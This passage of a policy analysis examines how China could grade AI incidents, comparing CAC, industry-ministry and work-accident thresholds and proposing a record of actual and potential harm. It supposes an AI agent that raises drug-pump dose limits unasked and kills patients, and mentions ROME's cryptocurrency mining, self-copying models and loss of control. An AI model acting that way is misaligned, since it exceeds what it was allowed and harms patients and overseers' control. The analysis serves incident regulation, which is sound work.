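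TC260 is already following the third design. *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (China Briefing, 2026) reports that the committee invited organisations in July 2026 to help draft documents on AI security in finance, healthcare and broadcasting. Guides like these can address problems specific to a sector, so a healthcare guide could explain how to handle a wrong dose. But an agent that books and pays for hospital appointments might fall under several guides, and a farming robot might fall under none.

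National standards also carry more weight than guides. China Briefing notes that regulators often use recommended national standards to judge whether companies comply with laws, and that state-owned companies may require them in tenders. A software firm might therefore have to follow an AI incident standard to win a contract with a state bank, even if no law required it.

A separate standard would face objections if it were mandatory. SESEC describes a dispute over the planned mandatory standard for AI agents. Critics say the definition of an agent remains unclear and the technology is immature, and some worry that binding rules could hold back innovation. An AI incident standard would have the same problem with definitions, because its scope would depend on what counts as an AI system and a failure. It would be safer to start with a recommended standard, use it for a year or two and then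 make the parts that work binding.

### The industry ministry's separate table for data incidents

China has already tried something close to the fourth design in data security. In November 2024 the industry ministry brought into force an emergency plan for data security incidents in manufacturing, telecommunications and radio, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2024). The plan keeps the four grades but has its own definition and thresholds. Its definition covers tampering with, destroying, leaking, or illegally obtaining or using data, if this harms national security, the public interest, or the rights of people or organisations.

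| Effect of the incident | Particularly major | Major | Relatively major | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications outage or serious malfunction | 24 hours | 12 hours | 8 hours | Under 8 hours |
| Direct economic loss | 1 billion yuan | 100 million yuan | 50 million yuan | Under 50 million yuan |
| People whose personal information is involved | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million | Under 1 million |
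| People whose sensitive personal information is involved | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 | Under 100,000 |

The first three columns give the minimum for each grade, and meeting any one threshold is enough. For the top two grades, the outage must also affect important networks or systems. The ministry added industry-specific conditions, such as widespread factory stoppages and interference with important radio frequencies.

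The plan shows that a regulator can adapt the grades without waiting for a national standard. It also has some legal force, since regulators can summon companies that don't follow it or penalize them under existing laws. The CAC could issue a similar plan for AI incidents, which might be the fastest route to binding rules.

The drawback is that the same grade now means different things. Suppose someone tampers with a telecommunications company's data, and its network, which is critical infrastructure, stops completely for seven hours. Under the CAC's Grading Guide, the incident is particularly major because the outage lasted more than six hours. Under the ministry's plan, it is only general if judged by the outage alone, because the outage lasted less than eight hours. An official told that the incident is "general" needs to know which table the company used.

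A third table for AI would make this worse unless TC260 copied existing thresholds wherever it could. The two regulators already use the same thresholds for leaks of ordinary personal information, so an AI standard should use them too. It could also adopt the ministry's lower thresholds for sensitive information, which would suit chatbots that people consult about health or marriage.

### Grading deaths and injuries

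The CAC's numerical thresholds don't cover deaths or injuries, but China has graded workplace accidents by both since 2007. The State Council's *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例* (2007), a regulation on reporting and investigating work accidents, sets these thresholds:

| Harm | Particularly major | Major | Relatively major | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30 or more | 10–29 | 3–9 | 1–2 |
| Serious injuries | 100 or more | 50–99 | 10–49 | 1–9 |
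| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan or more | 50 million to under 100 million | 10 million to under 50 million | Under 10 million |

The regulation counts acute industrial poisoning as a serious injury, but it doesn't apply to pollution or nuclear accidents, so China already uses separate rules where the harm is very different.

These figures would help with the clearest failures of the current scheme. If a ransomware attack closed an emergency department and three patients died as a result, the incident would be graded relatively major, and the hospital would have to report it. An AI standard could apply the same figures to a care robot that drops patients or a driverless bus that hits people in a queue.

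If a chatbot's advice killed one person, the incident would still be graded only as general, and companies don't have to report general incidents to the CAC. A low grade matters less under the work-accident rules, because the State Council's regulation forbids anyone to delay or omit a report of an accident of any grade. An AI standard would need a similar rule. The simplest would be to require a report whenever an AI system may have contributed to a death, and to use the grade only to decide how far up the government the report goes.

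TC260 should borrow the figures for deaths and injuries but not those for financial losses. A loss of 30 million yuan is major under the CAC's Guide, relatively major under the work-accident rules and general under the industry ministry's plan. Companies already have to follow the CAC's figures for cybersecurity incidents, so keeping those would be easiest.

The injury figures don't explicitly include psychological harm, so a companion chatbot that deepened hundreds of users' delusions might not reach any threshold. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores AI incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and human rights violations. This method would capture more harm, but it would take much longer than counting deaths, and a company may have only four hours to report.

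### What Chinese experts have said

Chinese experts seem to have published little on how to grade AI incidents. They have written much more about grading AI risks, but that work gives only indirect support to any of the four designs.

The strongest criticism of existing methods comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. In the foreword to *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, the academy argues that AI risks have more complex and varied sources than traditional cybersecurity and data security risks, and that traditional management mechanisms are hard to adapt to AI. This favours new rules for AI, but it concerns management in general, not incident grades.

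*生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma, 2026) reports remarks by Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, at a January 2026 conference on the system of protection levels for computer networks. Wu said regulators won't dare to manage AI safety until they know how to measure, supervise and handle it. He said industries such as power and finance also need to know how much damage an AI error could do and who would be responsible. An incident scale could help with the measurement, but Wu didn't propose one in the reported remarks.

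Other scholars focus on prevention. Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers from Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan universities, want TC260 to write a new standard under which developers would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and plan safeguards for each one. They also describe a proposal by Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and two co-authors to match types of AI risk to regulatory tools. China's "classified and graded regulation" (分类分级监管) draws partly on that proposal. "Graded" here means that officials grade what they regulate, such as a risk or a system, rather than an accident it has caused.

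The same is true of Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines, which apply to models, not incidents. Concordia AI suggests that the Generative AI Response Guide's procedures could help with more advanced risks, which is closer to an argument for extending what exists.

Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has come closest to the subject. With Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, he led the work on the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The report recommends common fields for incident reports, including the systems involved and the type and severity of harm, and wants organisations to share near misses. It defines an AI incident by consequences such as physical injury, damage to infrastructure, loss of property or violation of rights, so an event needn't damage a computer to qualify.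 It also suggests making countries' existing incident classifications work together, without requiring them all to adopt one system. (The writing group says these views don't represent any institution or country.)

China would have few foreign examples to follow. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

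TC260 has shown its preference mainly through its actions. It kept the cybersecurity categories for generative AI incidents but wrote a new five-level scheme for AI risks. In spring 2026 it created a working group on AI security with 89 member organisations, including Microsoft's and Amazon's Chinese subsidiaries. SESEC reports that at its first meeting the group discussed eight proposals for new projects and five standards already in development. None of the projects SESEC describes is a standard for grading incidents. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, also directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the group has ready access to people who have tested models for dangerous capabilities.

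Expertise alone won't ensure that a new standard covers those capabilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that in its February 2024 document on generative AI, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The later national standard's list of 31 risks doesn't include weapons or loss of control.

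### The case for building on what exists

*National Cyber Incident Classification* (2025), a handbook for governments from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), recommends building on existing structures wherever possible, because they provide a sound legal and policy basis. China isn't among the OSCE's 57 states, but it has such a basis in its Reporting Measures. Companies know the four grades, provincial offices receive the reports, and the CAC has a form and a hotline.

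Cybersecurity rules can also cover incidents that no attacker caused. The handbook notes that many cyber incidents result from accidents or technical failures, and recommends studying these causes separately from the activities of hostile groups. GB/T 20986-2023 likewise covers floods, broken equipment and staff mistakes. It could also cover an AI agent that deletes the wrong files without changing the nature of the standard.

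The OSCE advises governments to keep long-term comparisons possible when they change a classification system. If China moved AI-assisted intrusions out of the network-attack category in 2027, officials might mistake the relabeling for a fall in hacking. Keeping these intrusions in the category and adding a question about AI's role would avoid this.

However, the existing categories lead people to focus on attackers and content. Malicious programs, network attacks and information content account for 39 of the standard's 76 subcategories. Counting subcategories is a crude measure, but the reporting form also has a space for clues about the attacker.

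The OSCE warns that a process designed for one sector may not work in another, and that people in other sectors may not trust it. Its handbook describes two fictional countries, modelled loosely on real practice. One plans a single government portal for all kinds of incident but has to abandon it because different reports involve different organisations. The country still makes sure that nobody has to report the same event twice.

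China could write a separate AI standard without creating a separate reporting office, which would be a good compromise. A company would send one report to the CAC, which would forward reports of deaths to the health authorities and reports of factory accidents to the work-safety authorities.

TC260 could also follow the handbook's advice to test a system on past events before launching it. It could give companies the facts of ROME's cryptocurrency mining, the 2023 deepfake fraud in Fuzhou and the release of GLM-5.3, and ask them to grade each event under both an annex and a separate standard. If the companies' grades for ROME varied widely, the committee would know that its definitions needed work.

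The test would also help set thresholds. According to the OSCE, officials and companies may lose interest in a system that receives very few incidents, while too many will overwhelm it. Requiring a report for every false chatbot answer would overwhelm the CAC, but if only incidents with 30 deaths counted, years might pass without a report.

### A record with two parts

A separate standard could solve much of the problem by recording actual and potential harm separately. Perset and Aranda make the same distinction in the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards. In a Chinese record, the first part would grade actual harm using the four existing grades, with the State Council's figures for deaths and injuries added, and the second part would describe the harm that could still occur.

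The industry ministry's plan already contains most of the second part. It has four warning colours, each matched to the grade of incident that may follow:

- red: particularly major
- orange: major
- yellow: relatively major
- blue: general

A company that thinks a relatively major or worse data incident may happen must immediately tell the local regulator. Under the ministry's plan, regulators choose the warning's colour, and can consult experts and companies first. They change or lift the warning as the danger changes. Using colours for AI warnings would also help keep them from being confused with the grades of incidents that have already happened.

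Regulators would still need a way to choose the colour without guessing probabilities. One precedent is *交通基础设施建设工程事故分级标准*, a grading table for transport construction accidents on the website of the Meizhou city government in Guangdong. It uses the same death thresholds as the work-accident rules but also counts people whose lives were in danger. If a tunnel collapses and traps 12 workers, the accident is major even if rescuers get them all out alive.

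Suppose a company in Nanjing supplies an AI agent that manages drug pumps in 40 hospitals. After an update, the agent raises the pumps' dose limits to finish treatments on schedule. Nobody asked it to, and no attacker is involved. By 9 p.m., one patient at one hospital has died and three others there are seriously injured. Another 60 patients at other hospitals are connected to pumps running the same version. The company restores the old version overnight, but two of the injured patients die.

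| Part of the record | 9 p.m. | 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Type and cause | Improper operation; AI system, unintentional, after release | Same |
| Actual harm | General: one death, three serious injuries | Relatively major: three deaths, one serious injury |
| Potential harm | Red: 60 more lives in danger | Warning lifted |

Under the current rules, the hospital probably wouldn't have to report this to the CAC at either time, and a report under the medical-device rules could take a week. If the red warning triggered a report within four hours, officials could alert the other 39 hospitals that night. By morning the actual harm is worse but the danger has passed, and a single grade couldn't show both.

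Counting the people in danger doesn't work when the incident is the discovery of a dangerous capability. If a laboratory finds that its model can help a novice make a nerve agent, there is no identifiable group to count, and the number of possible victims could be zero or a whole city. A short list of triggers would work better. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes a framework for escalating some events before anyone confirms harm, because there may be little time to act. These events include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model.

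China could give each trigger a starting colour and adjust it according to the remaining safeguards, much as the international nuclear event scale does. The nerve-agent finding might be yellow while the model stayed on the laboratory's servers and red if the laboratory planned to publish the weights. The grade for actual harm would stay blank until someone was hurt.

Loss of control is the hardest trigger to define. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an event should start an emergency response. A broad trigger would give ROME's cryptocurrency mining the same warning colour as a model that had copied itself to servers its developers couldn't reach. A simple test would be whether developers can still shut the system down. ROME's engineers apparently could, so the mining would get a blue warning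 at most.
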